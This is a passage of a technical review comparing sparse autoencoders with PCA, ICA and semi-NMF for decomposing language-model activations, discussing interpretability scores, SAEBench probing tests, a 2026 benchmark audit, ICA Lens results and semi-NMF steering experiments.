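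SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones, so their advantage over PCA on this test doesn't depend on having more directions.

The preliminary tests also covered an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, using between 40 and 150 directions per method. SAE latents were more interpretable than single neurons, but PCA and ICA directions were not. About the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable, and the others the group tested were no better than neurons. Because the group took components in order of variance, PCA's average depended on how many it tested. Thirty components are a fifth of a sample of 150 but only 1.5% of the whole basis, so the average probably overstated how interpretable the basis is as a whole.

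### When a combined score misleads

In the preliminary tests on the residual stream, SAE latents scored no higher than individual entries of the activation vector. But when the group scored highly active fragments and random fragments separately, SAE latents beat every baseline on both.

The two results are compatible because the combined score rewards distinguishing the two kinds of fragment. Some entries of the residual stream stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. A description like "numeric text" is enough to identify such a passage, but not to predict which of its tokens have the highest coefficients.

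Suppose a direction has an average coefficient of 8 in the highly active fragments and 2 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Predicting 8 for every token in the first group and 2 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.95 with the actual values, even though it explains none of the variation within either group.

Another latent might have strength 8 on three tokens in each highly active fragment and one token in each random fragment, and zero on all others. A prediction that only distinguishes the two kinds of fragment then has a correlation of just 0.09, so the description has to pick out the right tokens to score well. A high combined score is therefore much easier to get for a direction that follows the subject of a whole passage, as a leading principal component may.

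The later paper did find a clear SAE advantage on the combined score in the early residual layers of the same model. Better-trained dictionaries could explain that change, but they can't explain why individual residual entries beat random directions in the preliminary tests and did no better than random in the paper. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, all the scores fell, but SAE latents still outscored the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

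### What the bias and ReLU contribute

The learned bias in an SAE's encoder is almost always negative, so a latent is active only above a threshold. This removes much of the weak interference from other features. A principal component has no threshold, so it is positive on half of all tokens if its coefficients are symmetric about zero. SAE latents might score higher because of their thresholds, even if their directions were no better.

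The group tested this on the MLP layer by removing the bias from SAE latents and by adding a threshold (a negative bias and ReLU) to the baselines. Without their biases, SAE latents still had clearly higher combined scores than neurons or random directions. Adding a threshold to random directions did not noticeably change their combined scores. On random fragments alone, though, SAE latents without a bias were almost useless. The latents' directions thus seem to explain most of their advantage on the combined score, but predicting activity in ordinary text also requires the threshold.

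A threshold can even lower the combined score. The procedure uses only random fragments in which the direction's activity varies, so a latent that is usually zero must be active somewhere in each one. This makes the random fragments more similar to the highly active ones and harder to distinguish from them using a description.

As a more direct control for PCA, Cunningham and colleagues let only a fixed number of components be active on each token, equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE. This form of adaptive PCA closed only a small part of the gap in scores, so choosing components separately for each token doesn't make them much easier to explain.

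### What the leading components encode

The first component often follows a property that has little to do with meaning. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that the first component of Gemma-2-2B's layer 0 activations on single words mainly represented word length. This distorted comparisons such as "Austria is to Vienna as Switzerland is to Bern", because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. Removing such directions, some of which had no clear linguistic meaning, made the relations between words much more regular.

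A component can be easy to interpret without being useful for finding concepts. Examples include components that track word length, word frequency (which dominated the first PCA axes of static word embeddings), or the massive activations of a few unusual tokens.

PCA ranks components by variance, so it can place a frequent feature above a much stronger but rarer one. A feature that is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always at strength $s$, has variance $s^2p(1-p)$. Arabic script, present on 0.13% of tokens at strength 10, would have a variance of 0.13. A feature present on half of all tokens at strength 1 would have a variance of 0.25, so PCA would rank it higher.

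Correlations between features can make the leading components interpretable and the rest mixed. Suppose a model has 100 features with orthogonal directions and variance 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.1 because all of them occur mainly in source code. The first component is then

$$\tfrac{1}{10}(D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_{100}),$$

and its variance is $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$. Its coefficient is high when many of the features are present, so "source code" would be a good description. The other 99 components all have variance 0.9. With equal variances, sampling noise again determines how each component mixes the features. A few broad themes followed by a long list of mixtures is also what the preliminary tests found in the MLP layer, and this example needs no superposition to produce it.

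Variance also predicts interpretability poorly among SAE latents. Cunningham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02 between the variance of a latent's coefficients and its interpretability score. The correlation was about 0.2 for skewness, and the paper gives both 0.15 and 0.24 for kurtosis. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the heavy-tailed directions ICA looks for are easier to interpret than the high-variance directions PCA looks for.

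### How SAE directions spread over principal components

SAE decoder directions are spread unevenly through the space. Li and colleagues treated them as a cloud of points and computed the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. An even spread would make the eigenvalues roughly equal, but they followed a power law, with the steepest slope in the middle layers. So although each latent has its own direction, many of these directions lie partly in a shared subspace of lower dimension.

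Subject matter accounts for some of this crowding. Li and colleagues studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They grouped latents by how often they were active in the same 256-token block, without using their directions, and found one group for code and mathematics and another for English text. Latents in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than chance would explain. When features that occur together also have similar directions, their combined variance along the shared direction is even greater than in the source-code example, and PCA is likely to rank that direction among its first components.

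These eigenvalues describe the decoder directions, not the activations. They weight every latent equally, but a latent's contribution to the variance of the activations depends on how often and how strongly it is active. A power law also doesn't mean that each latent lies along one or two components. In the source-code example, each feature has 1% of its squared length along the first component and 99% spread over the others.

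### Patching a model's answer

Automated interpretation checks only when a direction is active, not whether the model uses it. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the model uses it with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is Bob. In a second version, Vanessa replaced Bob.

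They ran Pythia-410M on both versions and recorded the coefficients at one layer. They then changed the original activation $x$ at each token to

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar c_j - c_j)\,D_j ,$$

where $c_j$ and $\bar c_j$ are the coefficients in the original and second versions, and $F$ is the set of directions to patch. The remaining layers processed the result as usual. The measure of success was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions after patching and its predictions for the second version, which is zero if the two are identical. An automated search over 50 examples decided the order in which to patch directions, separately for each method.

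At layer 11, patching SAE latents reached a given KL divergence with fewer directions and a smaller change to the activations than patching principal components did. An SAE trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

PCA is better for reproducing the second version exactly. Patching all its components turns $x$ into the activation from that version, so the KL divergence falls to zero. Patching every SAE latent does not change whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the sparser dictionaries stopped at a higher divergence. SAEs are better at making most of the change with few directions, but this experiment shows that for only one simple task.

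### PCA on SAEBench

*SAEBench* fits PCA to 200 million activations and treats each component as a latent. In its automated interpretation test, GPT-4o mini describes a latent, then predicts whether each of 14 passages activates it. Ten of the passages are random, and four are chosen because they activate the latent. Latents from the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models consistently scored well above principal components, MLP neurons and individual entries of the residual stream.

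A yes-or-no question suits SAE latents better than principal components, because a latent is usually exactly zero and a component almost never is. The useful range of accuracy scores is also narrow, since answering "no" every time already gives 71% if the latent is inactive on all ten random passages.

High scores on this test don't require a trained language model either. *SAEBench* also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights. These SAEs scored only slightly lower on automated interpretation than SAEs for the trained model, and far higher than residual entries. A latent can therefore be easy to describe even if it represents nothing the language model learned.

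Sparse probing starts from a known concept, such as whether a biography describes a dentist. It averages each latent's coefficient over each text and selects the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. A logistic regression then classifies new texts using only those $k$ averages. The benchmark has 35 such tasks, including identifying professions, languages and news topics.

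On Gemma-2-2B, all the SAEs clearly beat a probe on $k$ residual entries, which had an accuracy of 0.65. They also beat PCA, and their lead grew substantially as $k$ increased from 1 to 5. *SAEBench* suggests that SAEs may be particularly good at capturing concepts that require several latents.

The selection rule may also put PCA at a disadvantage, because it doesn't account for the spread of the coefficients. Suppose a component with standard deviation 10 differs by 2 between the two classes, and another with standard deviation 0.5 differs by 1. The rule picks the first, although the second's difference is ten times as large relative to its spread. Principal components vary widely in scale, so this could happen often.

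Sparse probing measures how much a method concentrates a concept in a few coefficients, so PCA can score low without losing the concept. The full set of principal components contains the same information as the activation, and a probe on the whole residual stream of Pythia-1B was 94% accurate.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP) to test whether a method keeps related concepts apart. It trains one linear probe for each class in a set, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. For each class, it then finds the latents that contribute most to that probe and sets them to zero. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of probe $j$ before this change and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after zeroing the latents for class $i$, the score is

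$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) .$$

For example, if zeroing each class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 25 percentage points and the accuracy of the other probes by 2, the score is 0.23. *SAEBench* prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative. The benchmark repeats the test with 5 to 500 latents and reports its main results for 20.

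*SAEBench*'s conclusions about PCA cover automated interpretation and sparse probing, but not TPP. It did not systematically evaluate ICA, which *ICA Lens* (2026) later tested with sparse probing and TPP.

### The 2026 audit

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested whether these measures can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. The paper first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

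| Measure | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Expanded sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Expanded sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The most reliable measure in the audit was the expanded version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses its regularisation strength by cross-validation. For TPP with 50 latents, a single run of each of two SAEs would be enough to distinguish them only if their scores differed by almost as much as the average score.

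TPP is noisy, but the more serious problem is that its score with 50 or more latents fell as training went on for every SAE that Chanin tested.

He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so he could measure how closely each dictionary matched the true directions. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, and he assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. For those features, sparse probing with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with dictionary quality. The correlation for TPP was −0.03 with ten latents and 0.60 with 500. With 500 latents, however, TPP had a higher correlation, 0.71, for the rarer features, which he assumed the SAEs had not learned.

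Sparse probing also has limits. For nearly every SAE, probes using 16 latents classified single common features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When sparse probing with one latent was used to compare four similar SAE designs for Gemma-2-2B, a different design scored highest for each of three training seeds.

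SAEs beat PCA consistently on automated interpretation, and their lead on sparse probing grows with $k$, so random noise is unlikely to explain the difference. But a measure that ranks SAEs correctly against one another could still be biased against PCA, for instance through sparse probing's selection rule. The artificial activations also couldn't validate automated interpretation, because they come with no text to describe.

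In 2023, random directions scored far below SAE latents on automated interpretation, but Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines matched trained SAEs. The result may therefore depend heavily on how researchers build the baseline and turn its directions into coefficients.

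## How do independent components of transformer layers compare with SAE latents?

Cunningham and colleagues found ICA components less interpretable than SAE latents in 2023, but their ICA fit may have been poor. They used the general-purpose FastICA program from scikit-learn. In *ICA Lens* (June 2026), Sida Liu and Feijiang Han argue that FastICA often fails to converge on transformer activations unless it is adapted to them, and that this has made ICA look weaker than it is. They report that, with a more careful fit, ICA is competitive with public SAEs on sparse probing and beats them on targeted probe perturbation (TPP) when only a few directions are changed.

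Liu and Han studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They fitted ICA to one million residual stream activations from each layer, and separately to the token embeddings. They argue for ICA largely because it needs less training data than SAEs often do. Google DeepMind used between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each of its Gemma 2 SAEs, although Delisle and Tan trained theirs on five million.

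### Getting FastICA to settle

FastICA converges when every direction has almost stopped turning between iterations. The usual measure is one minus the absolute cosine between a direction's old and new positions, and the program accepts a fit when the largest value falls below 0.0001, or a turn of about 0.8 degrees. A single direction that keeps oscillating can therefore prevent a layer from converging, even if the other 767 have settled. On a million raw GPT-2 activations, only 2 of the 12 layers converged within the iteration limit.

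Liu and Han made three changes:

1. **Row normalisation.** They divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening.
2. **A 95% rule.** If a layer fails the strict test, they accept it when 95% of its components have settled, and mark the others as unstable.
3. **Refitting.** If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

They found by experiment that row normalisation helps, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose activations are Gaussian in every direction, except that 1% of tokens have ten times the usual norm. If $s$ is the norm relative to an ordinary token, the excess kurtosis in every direction is

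$$3\left(\frac{E[s^4]}{E[s^2]^2} - 1\right) = 3\left(\frac{100.99}{1.99^2} - 1\right) \approx 73.5 .$$

These tails are as heavy as those of many real features, but they are the same in all directions, so ICA cannot use them to choose a rotation. Dividing each activation vector by its norm removes them.

The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed, for different numbers of activations:

| Activations | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, with 95% rule | Normalised, with 95% rule |
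|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the first two changes together raise the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and reduce total iterations by 21.5%. Normalisation alone adds six layers. The 95% rule adds two more by lowering the standard for acceptance, not by improving the components. But with 100,000 activations, normalisation makes no difference to the number of accepted layers.

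Convergence doesn't show that the components are real. ICA converged on nine layers with only 1,000 normalised activations, barely more than the 768 dimensions, so noise alone could have produced spiky directions. A better check is to refit from different random starts and see which components recur, but Liu and Han don't report doing this. Noise is a much smaller risk with a million activations, which is about 1,300 per dimension for GPT-2 and 430 for Gemma.

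Refitting FastICA with $m < d$ components normally discards the directions of low variance, because the whitening step keeps only the first $m$ principal components. Such refits were probably common for Gemma, since the 47 components that Liu and Han sampled from its transformer layers all have index numbers of 890 or below, although the model has 2,304 dimensions.

They have since released fuller fits. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* lists 768 components for each of the 12 layers, and *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 2,304 for each of the 26. The fits ran for exactly 20 iterations on every GPT-2 layer and exactly 50 on every Gemma layer, which suggests that the number of iterations was set in advance. Neither page gives convergence figures, so it isn't clear whether these fits would pass the original test.

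It is also unclear whether instability explains the low ICA scores of 2023. Liu and Han did not repeat the automated interpretation test or compare the interpretability of settled and unsettled components. They keep the unsettled ones for inspection because these can still have a recognisable pattern.

### Heavier tails than SAE directions

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of ICA directions, SAE decoder directions and 32,768 random directions per layer, using the same normalised activations for all three. Random directions were close to Gaussian in every model. SAE directions had clearly heavier tails, and ICA directions had the heaviest. The components they later sampled for inspection had a median excess kurtosis of about 24 in GPT-2, 17 in Gemma and 22 in Qwen.

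ICA ranks first on kurtosis almost by construction, because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because the SAE training objective does not include kurtosis, but it is not very surprising, since training rewards sparse coefficients, which have heavy tails. Liu and Han conclude that heavy tails are a common mark of learned features, and that ICA searches directly for something that SAEs find indirectly.

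The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. An ICA component has a reading direction, whose dot product with an activation gives the coefficient, and a writing direction, which is its row of $D$. Liu and Han used reading directions for ICA but decoder directions, which are writing directions, for SAEs. If two independent features with equally heavy tails have writing directions 60 degrees apart, projecting onto the first gives $c_1 + \tfrac12 c_2$, which has 68% of the excess kurtosis of $c_1$. An SAE's encoder can remove some of this interference, so SAE latents probably have heavier tails than projections onto the decoder directions.

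### How much context a component needs

High kurtosis shows that a component is unusual, but not what kind of text it responds to. Liu and Han therefore introduced the effective receptive field (ERF), which estimates how many preceding tokens a component depends on. They calculate it as follows:

1. Find the token with the component's strongest coefficient, ignoring sign. Keep all tokens whose coefficient has the same sign and is more than half as strong, which usually gives about 20.
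2. For each of these tokens, rerun the model on only the last $k$ tokens of the text up to and including that one, for $k = 1, 2, \dots, 11$.
3. Record the smallest $k$ at which the component is again among the 15 strongest and has its original sign. If this never happens, record 11.
4. Average the results.

A GPT-2 component for the word "after" has an ERF of 1, since the word alone is enough to activate it. Another GPT-2 component responds when news reports refer to a spokesperson and has an ERF of 5.3. A Gemma component that responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives has an ERF of 8.6. Components that depend on a single token dominate the early layers, and later layers have more that need context, but every depth has both kinds. The components with the longest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers.

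Components with higher kurtosis tend to have shorter ERFs, with a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han suggest that this explains why Cunningham and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between kurtosis and interpretability scores. A component that responds to one word is easy to describe because its strongest examples all contain that word, while one that depends on a whole paragraph is harder to recognise from short fragments.

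Frequency may also account for part of the correlation. A feature present on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, has an excess kurtosis of 95, while one present on 5% has an excess kurtosis of 15. A topic can last for many tokens, so it may have lower kurtosis than a rare word simply because it is present more often. The correlation also has clear exceptions, such as a Qwen component labelled as responding to memorised strings in code. Its excess kurtosis is 184, but 11 tokens of context were not enough to reactivate it.

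### An audit of 150 components

To find out whether people can understand the components, Liu and Han had expert annotators examine 50 per model, chosen at random from those that had converged. For each component, the annotators looked at whichever end had the strongest example. They proposed a label, wrote sentences that should or should not activate the component if the label was right, and revised the label until the results matched it.

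| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

In one test, replacing "after" with "when" in a sentence about playing outside after homework changed the "after" component's coefficient from −22.4 to −1.0. A component for video-game language had a coefficient of 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, but 0.2 on a sentence about leaving before dinner that had the same structure. The annotators classed 54 components as responding to particular words and 11 as responding to surface forms such as initial letters. Others respond to phrases, topics or patterns of repetition.

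A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and rated the support for each from 0 to 10. The tests supported 121 labels and partially supported the other 6, and 112 labels scored at least 8. Some labels became much narrower. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" became "scientific reference-title final period", which describes a punctuation mark in a particular place rather than a subject.

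The audit is good evidence that most ICA components respond to something a person can describe. It doesn't show whether they are easier or harder to describe than SAE latents, because the annotators did not label any SAE latents, principal components or random directions by the same procedure. The second expert also saw the original labels and chose the test sentences, which may have made agreement more likely. A label that works on chosen sentences may also predict a component's activity less well on ordinary text.

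Excess kurtosis could also be useful for screening components. Of the 150 audited components, ten have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and nine of those ten received a low-confidence or unclear label, compared with only six of the other 140. Nearly Gaussian components are therefore poor candidates for interpretation, although the annotators could see each component's kurtosis, so their judgements were not fully independent of it.

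### Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation

Liu and Han compared the methods on two tests from *SAEBench*. ICA coefficients can be positive or negative, so they split each component into two non-negative features, one for each sign, and did the same for PCA. They averaged sparse probing accuracy over eight datasets and two layers per model.

ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, an alternative to SAEs that needs less compute and builds its dictionary from stored activations. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries so that the first few latents can work without the rest. At layer 12 of Gemma, two small dictionaries taken from these SAEs scored below ICA, so ICA's good result does not come only from having fewer directions than a full SAE.

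Liu and Han take ICA's advantage over PCA as evidence that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to features than variance. Scale could explain part of that advantage, though, because the test's selection rule can favour principal components with large variance. ICA components all have the same variance, so they largely avoid this problem. Liu and Han don't mention rescaling the principal components. Yamagiwa and colleagues used whitened PCA as their control for word embeddings, and the same control here would separate the effect of scale from that of rotation.

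On TPP, ICA did better than public SAEs when the test zeroed a small or medium number of features. Zeroing ICA features quickly lowered the target probe's accuracy and changed the other probes comparatively little. As more features were zeroed, SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. The *ICA Lens* project page attributes this to ICA's smaller basis. Zeroing 500 features removes almost a third of the 1,536 in a full GPT-2 fit, but only 3% of those in an SAE with 16,384 latents.

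The TPP result deserves less weight than the probing result because ICA's lead is in tests with few features, and Chanin's audit found that TPP scores with only ten latents were unrelated to the quality of an SAE's dictionary. Liu and Han cite the audit and advise against relying on TPP alone.

Zeroing equal numbers of SAE latents and ICA components may also change the activations by different amounts. Zeroing an SAE latent affects only the tokens on which it is active, while zeroing one side of an ICA component affects every token with a coefficient of that sign. Liu and Han do not report how much each edit changed the activations. They also left PCA out of this test because it did worse at sparse probing, so the result doesn't show whether ICA has an advantage over other small bases.

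### How far the two dictionaries overlap

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity, this time using ICA's writing directions. Most matches were moderate, and this changed little from layer to layer. The table gives the lowest, median and highest values among the audited components. It also shows how the matching SAE latent ranked among all latents on the token where the ICA component was strongest.

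| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 (inactive) | 0.44 (1st) | 0.75 (14th) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 (inactive) | 0.43 (33rd) | 0.73 (3rd) |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 (inactive) | 0.42 (1st) | 0.68 (3rd) |

The median cosines are far above chance. If all the directions were random, the best match among 16,384 latents would have a cosine of about 0.15 in 768 dimensions and 0.09 in 2,304. But a cosine of 0.43 is not a close match, since the SAE direction accounts for only 18% of the squared length of the ICA direction.

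This doesn't necessarily mean that the methods find different features, because two SAEs may not agree with each other much better than ICA agrees with an SAE. Fel and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between SAEs trained from different seeds, but they used a vision model and a stricter matching rule, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Liu and Han suggest that the unmatched components may be structure that no single SAE latent captures well. Their examples support this only weakly. Of the three components with the lowest overlap, those from Gemma and Qwen have low-confidence labels and an excess kurtosis of 1.0 or less, so they may be mostly noise. The GPT-2 component responds clearly to the word "water", which an SAE might represent with several latents, none of which points in quite the same direction as the component.

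Close matches between components and latents can help to check labels. One Gemma component, labelled by annotators as female-centred narrative, had a cosine of 0.73 with an SAE latent whose public label was about affirmation and encouragement. That latent activated at 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, at 77.0 on the same sentence about a man, and at 40.8 when the man loved cars, football and video games instead. The public label looks wrong, but changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the pronoun did, so the annotators' label may also be incomplete.

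### Activity across a sentence

ICA components and SAE latents also differ in how their activity changes from word to word. Liu and Han compared the two in GPT-2 on a sentence about a woman who visits a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash. They selected the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE latent at each token, then plotted the activity of all of them over the whole sentence. Most SAE latents peaked on one token or a short span. Several ICA components changed more gradually, and some stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

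Liu and Han conclude that ICA components often follow the context, while SAE latents pick out particular events. This difference could also arise because an SAE sets weak activity to zero and ICA does not. Plotting the SAE's scores before its threshold, or adding a threshold to the ICA coefficients, would show how much of the difference comes from the directions themselves.

A longer passage shows that both kinds of activity need careful interpretation. It uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial bank and twice for a river bank. At the last use, which refers to a river bank, several of GPT-2's strongest ICA components relate to finance. This is understandable because the model has so far processed only "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a bank", and it can't use the later words about earth and the river to interpret an earlier one.

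### Limits of a compact basis

Even a perfect ICA fit returns at most $d$ components, so it cannot recover all the features in superposition. In *Future projects*, Liu and Han suggest fitting ICA to several kinds of text and comparing the results, because each kind may bring out different directions. Combining the components from these fits would give an overcomplete dictionary, and determining the coefficients would then require a further constraint, such as sparsity.

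Row normalisation also discards the length of each activation, so two activations that point the same way get the same ICA coefficients whatever their lengths. This may matter less than it seems, because transformer blocks usually rescale their input. But blocks add their output to the original residual stream, so the same output changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. The length can be stored separately as one number and used to restore the activation, but no ICA component can represent it.

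All the published comparisons use models with at most about two billion parameters, but Liu's Hugging Face page now includes a fit for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Memory becomes a problem at larger sizes because the method loads all the activations at once. A million activations of width 4,096 take about 16 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, not counting the whitened copy. *Future projects* describes this as a limitation for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

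Liu and Han have released their fits, code and annotations, so other groups can check the results. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of language models, featured ICA Lens among its community releases in November 2026. This makes the components easier to inspect but does not independently replicate the benchmark results.

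## Does semi-NMF of MLP activations match SAEs on causal tests?

In the main published comparison, semi-NMF components steered language models better than SAE latents did and often matched a supervised method. But the comparison was small, and some of its design choices may have favoured semi-NMF. The comparison is in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025), which has also appeared as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.

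### From groups of neurons to directions

The output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term per neuron. Neuron $i$ adds a fixed vector $v_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_2$, to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. Earlier work had found that many of these vectors promote a recognisable concept on their own. Shafran and colleagues look for groups of neurons that do so together:

1. Run sentences through the model and record the MLP activations for every token as the rows of $X$. Here $d$ is the number of MLP neurons, which is 3,072 in GPT-2 Small, 9,216 in Gemma-2-2B and 14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B.
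2. Factorize $X \approx CD$ by semi-NMF with 100, 200, 300 or 400 components.
3. During the fit, keep only the entries of each row of $D$ that are largest in magnitude, and set the rest to zero. Keeping 1% leaves about 92 neurons per component in Gemma and 143 in Llama. For GPT-2 they keep 5%, or about 154.
4. Map each component to a direction in the residual stream:

$$f_j = W_2 D_j^\top = \sum_i D_{ji}\, v_i .$$

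The factorization used very little text, only 200 sentences. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write ten sentences for each of 20 concepts chosen at random from Neuronpedia. If the sentences average 20 tokens, that is about 4,000 activations, or ten for each of 400 components. *ICA Lens* used a million activations per layer, by comparison.

With so few sentences, components can reflect the style of whoever wrote them. One component in Llama's first layer responds to "resonate" and its variations, in phrases such as "captivating blend of nostalgia and innovation that resonates". Language models often use such phrases, so this component may exist because of GPT-4o mini's style.

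### Do components detect the concepts in their labels?

The first test asks whether a component responds to the concept that its label describes. GPT-4o mini writes the label from the texts on which the component is most active, then writes five new sentences that express the concept and five that do not. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues find the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation. If $\bar a_{\text{concept}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{neutral}}$ are the averages of these values over each set of five, the score is

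$$S = \log \frac{\bar a_{\text{concept}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}} .$$

A score of zero means the component responds equally to both sets. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means it responds twice as strongly to the concept.

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with two kinds of SAE. For each layer, they drew 100 latents at random from large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They also trained small SAEs, with 100 latents each, on MLP activations from the same 200 sentences they used for semi-NMF.

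Across models and layers, more than 75% of semi-NMF components scored above zero. They generally matched or beat the public SAE latents, and they outscored the small SAEs. Scores were relatively high in the first layer of Llama and GPT-2, possibly because fewer attention blocks had mixed in information from other tokens. Adding components usually raised the scores but lowered them at layer 12 of Gemma.

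A direction unrelated to its label would score above zero about half the time, so most components seem to track their concepts. The comparison with public SAEs is less clear, because the score also depends on how much a direction overlaps with the mean activation. This overlap raises both similarities, which lowers the score even when the difference between them stays the same. For example, similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 1.10, while 0.6 and 0.4 give only 0.41. The public SAEs work on MLP outputs and semi-NMF works on MLP activations, and the means of these two may differ considerably in relative size.

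The test also uses only an SAE latent's direction, without the threshold that proved essential in Cunningham's experiments on ordinary text. Labels for the public SAE latents came from Neuronpedia's own pipeline, while those for semi-NMF came from the coefficients in $C$. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the direct link from $C$ to the texts may partly explain semi-NMF's scores.

### Why the small SAEs did worse

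Shafran and colleagues tuned the small SAEs extensively. At each of 14 layers, nine in Llama and five in Gemma, they tried two designs, three learning rates and three levels of sparsity. This gave them 252 SAEs and 2,520 saved checkpoints to choose from. But strong sparsity killed many latents, and weak sparsity left latents active on too many tokens. For Gemma, they dropped sparsity as a criterion and chose the checkpoints whose reconstructions changed the model's output least. They think that more tuning could make small SAEs more competitive.

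Dead latents were already a problem in MLP layers in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues reported that fewer than half the latents might be active enough to interpret in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons. An SAE with 100 latents for 14,336 neurons also lacks the overcomplete dictionary that SAEs normally have. The equal-size comparison is therefore good evidence that semi-NMF is easier to fit to a few hundred sentences, but it doesn't show much about how semi-NMF compares with an SAE trained under suitable conditions.

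### The steering test

The second test measures whether adding a component's direction makes the model write about the concept in its label. For each component, Shafran and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "I think that" and add the direction to its activations.
2. Adjust the strength until the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions reaches a target. They used seven targets, which allows them to compare methods at the same overall change in the predictions.
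3. Do the same with the direction reversed.
4. Sample eight continuations for each of the 14 combinations of target and sign, or 112 in total.
5. Have GPT-4o mini score the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they express the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, using prompts from the steering benchmark AxBench.

They report the best result among the 14 combinations for the concept score alone and for the harmonic mean of the concept and fluency scores. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. For example, a concept score of 2 and a fluency score of 0.5 give a harmonic mean of 0.8.

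The test covered five layers in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 100 semi-NMF components per layer. The unsupervised baselines were again 100 random latents from public SAEs and all 100 latents of the small SAEs. The supervised baseline was DiffMean, the mean activation on texts with a concept minus the mean on texts without it. For each concept that semi-NMF or an SAE had found, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 sentences with the concept and 72 without it.

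Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE at every layer tested, and it often matched or exceeded DiffMean. In early layers, concept scores were fairly high but combined scores were low, and fluency was especially poor at layer 0. A change in an early layer passes through all the remaining layers and can easily make the text incoherent.

Shafran and colleagues suggest that DiffMean does worse because its average includes unrelated content from the concept sentences, particularly in early layers, where each token's activation contains little information from its context. This is plausible, since most words in a sentence about music are unrelated to music on their own. Averaging only the relevant tokens in DiffMean would test the explanation.

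### Labels taken from the direction itself

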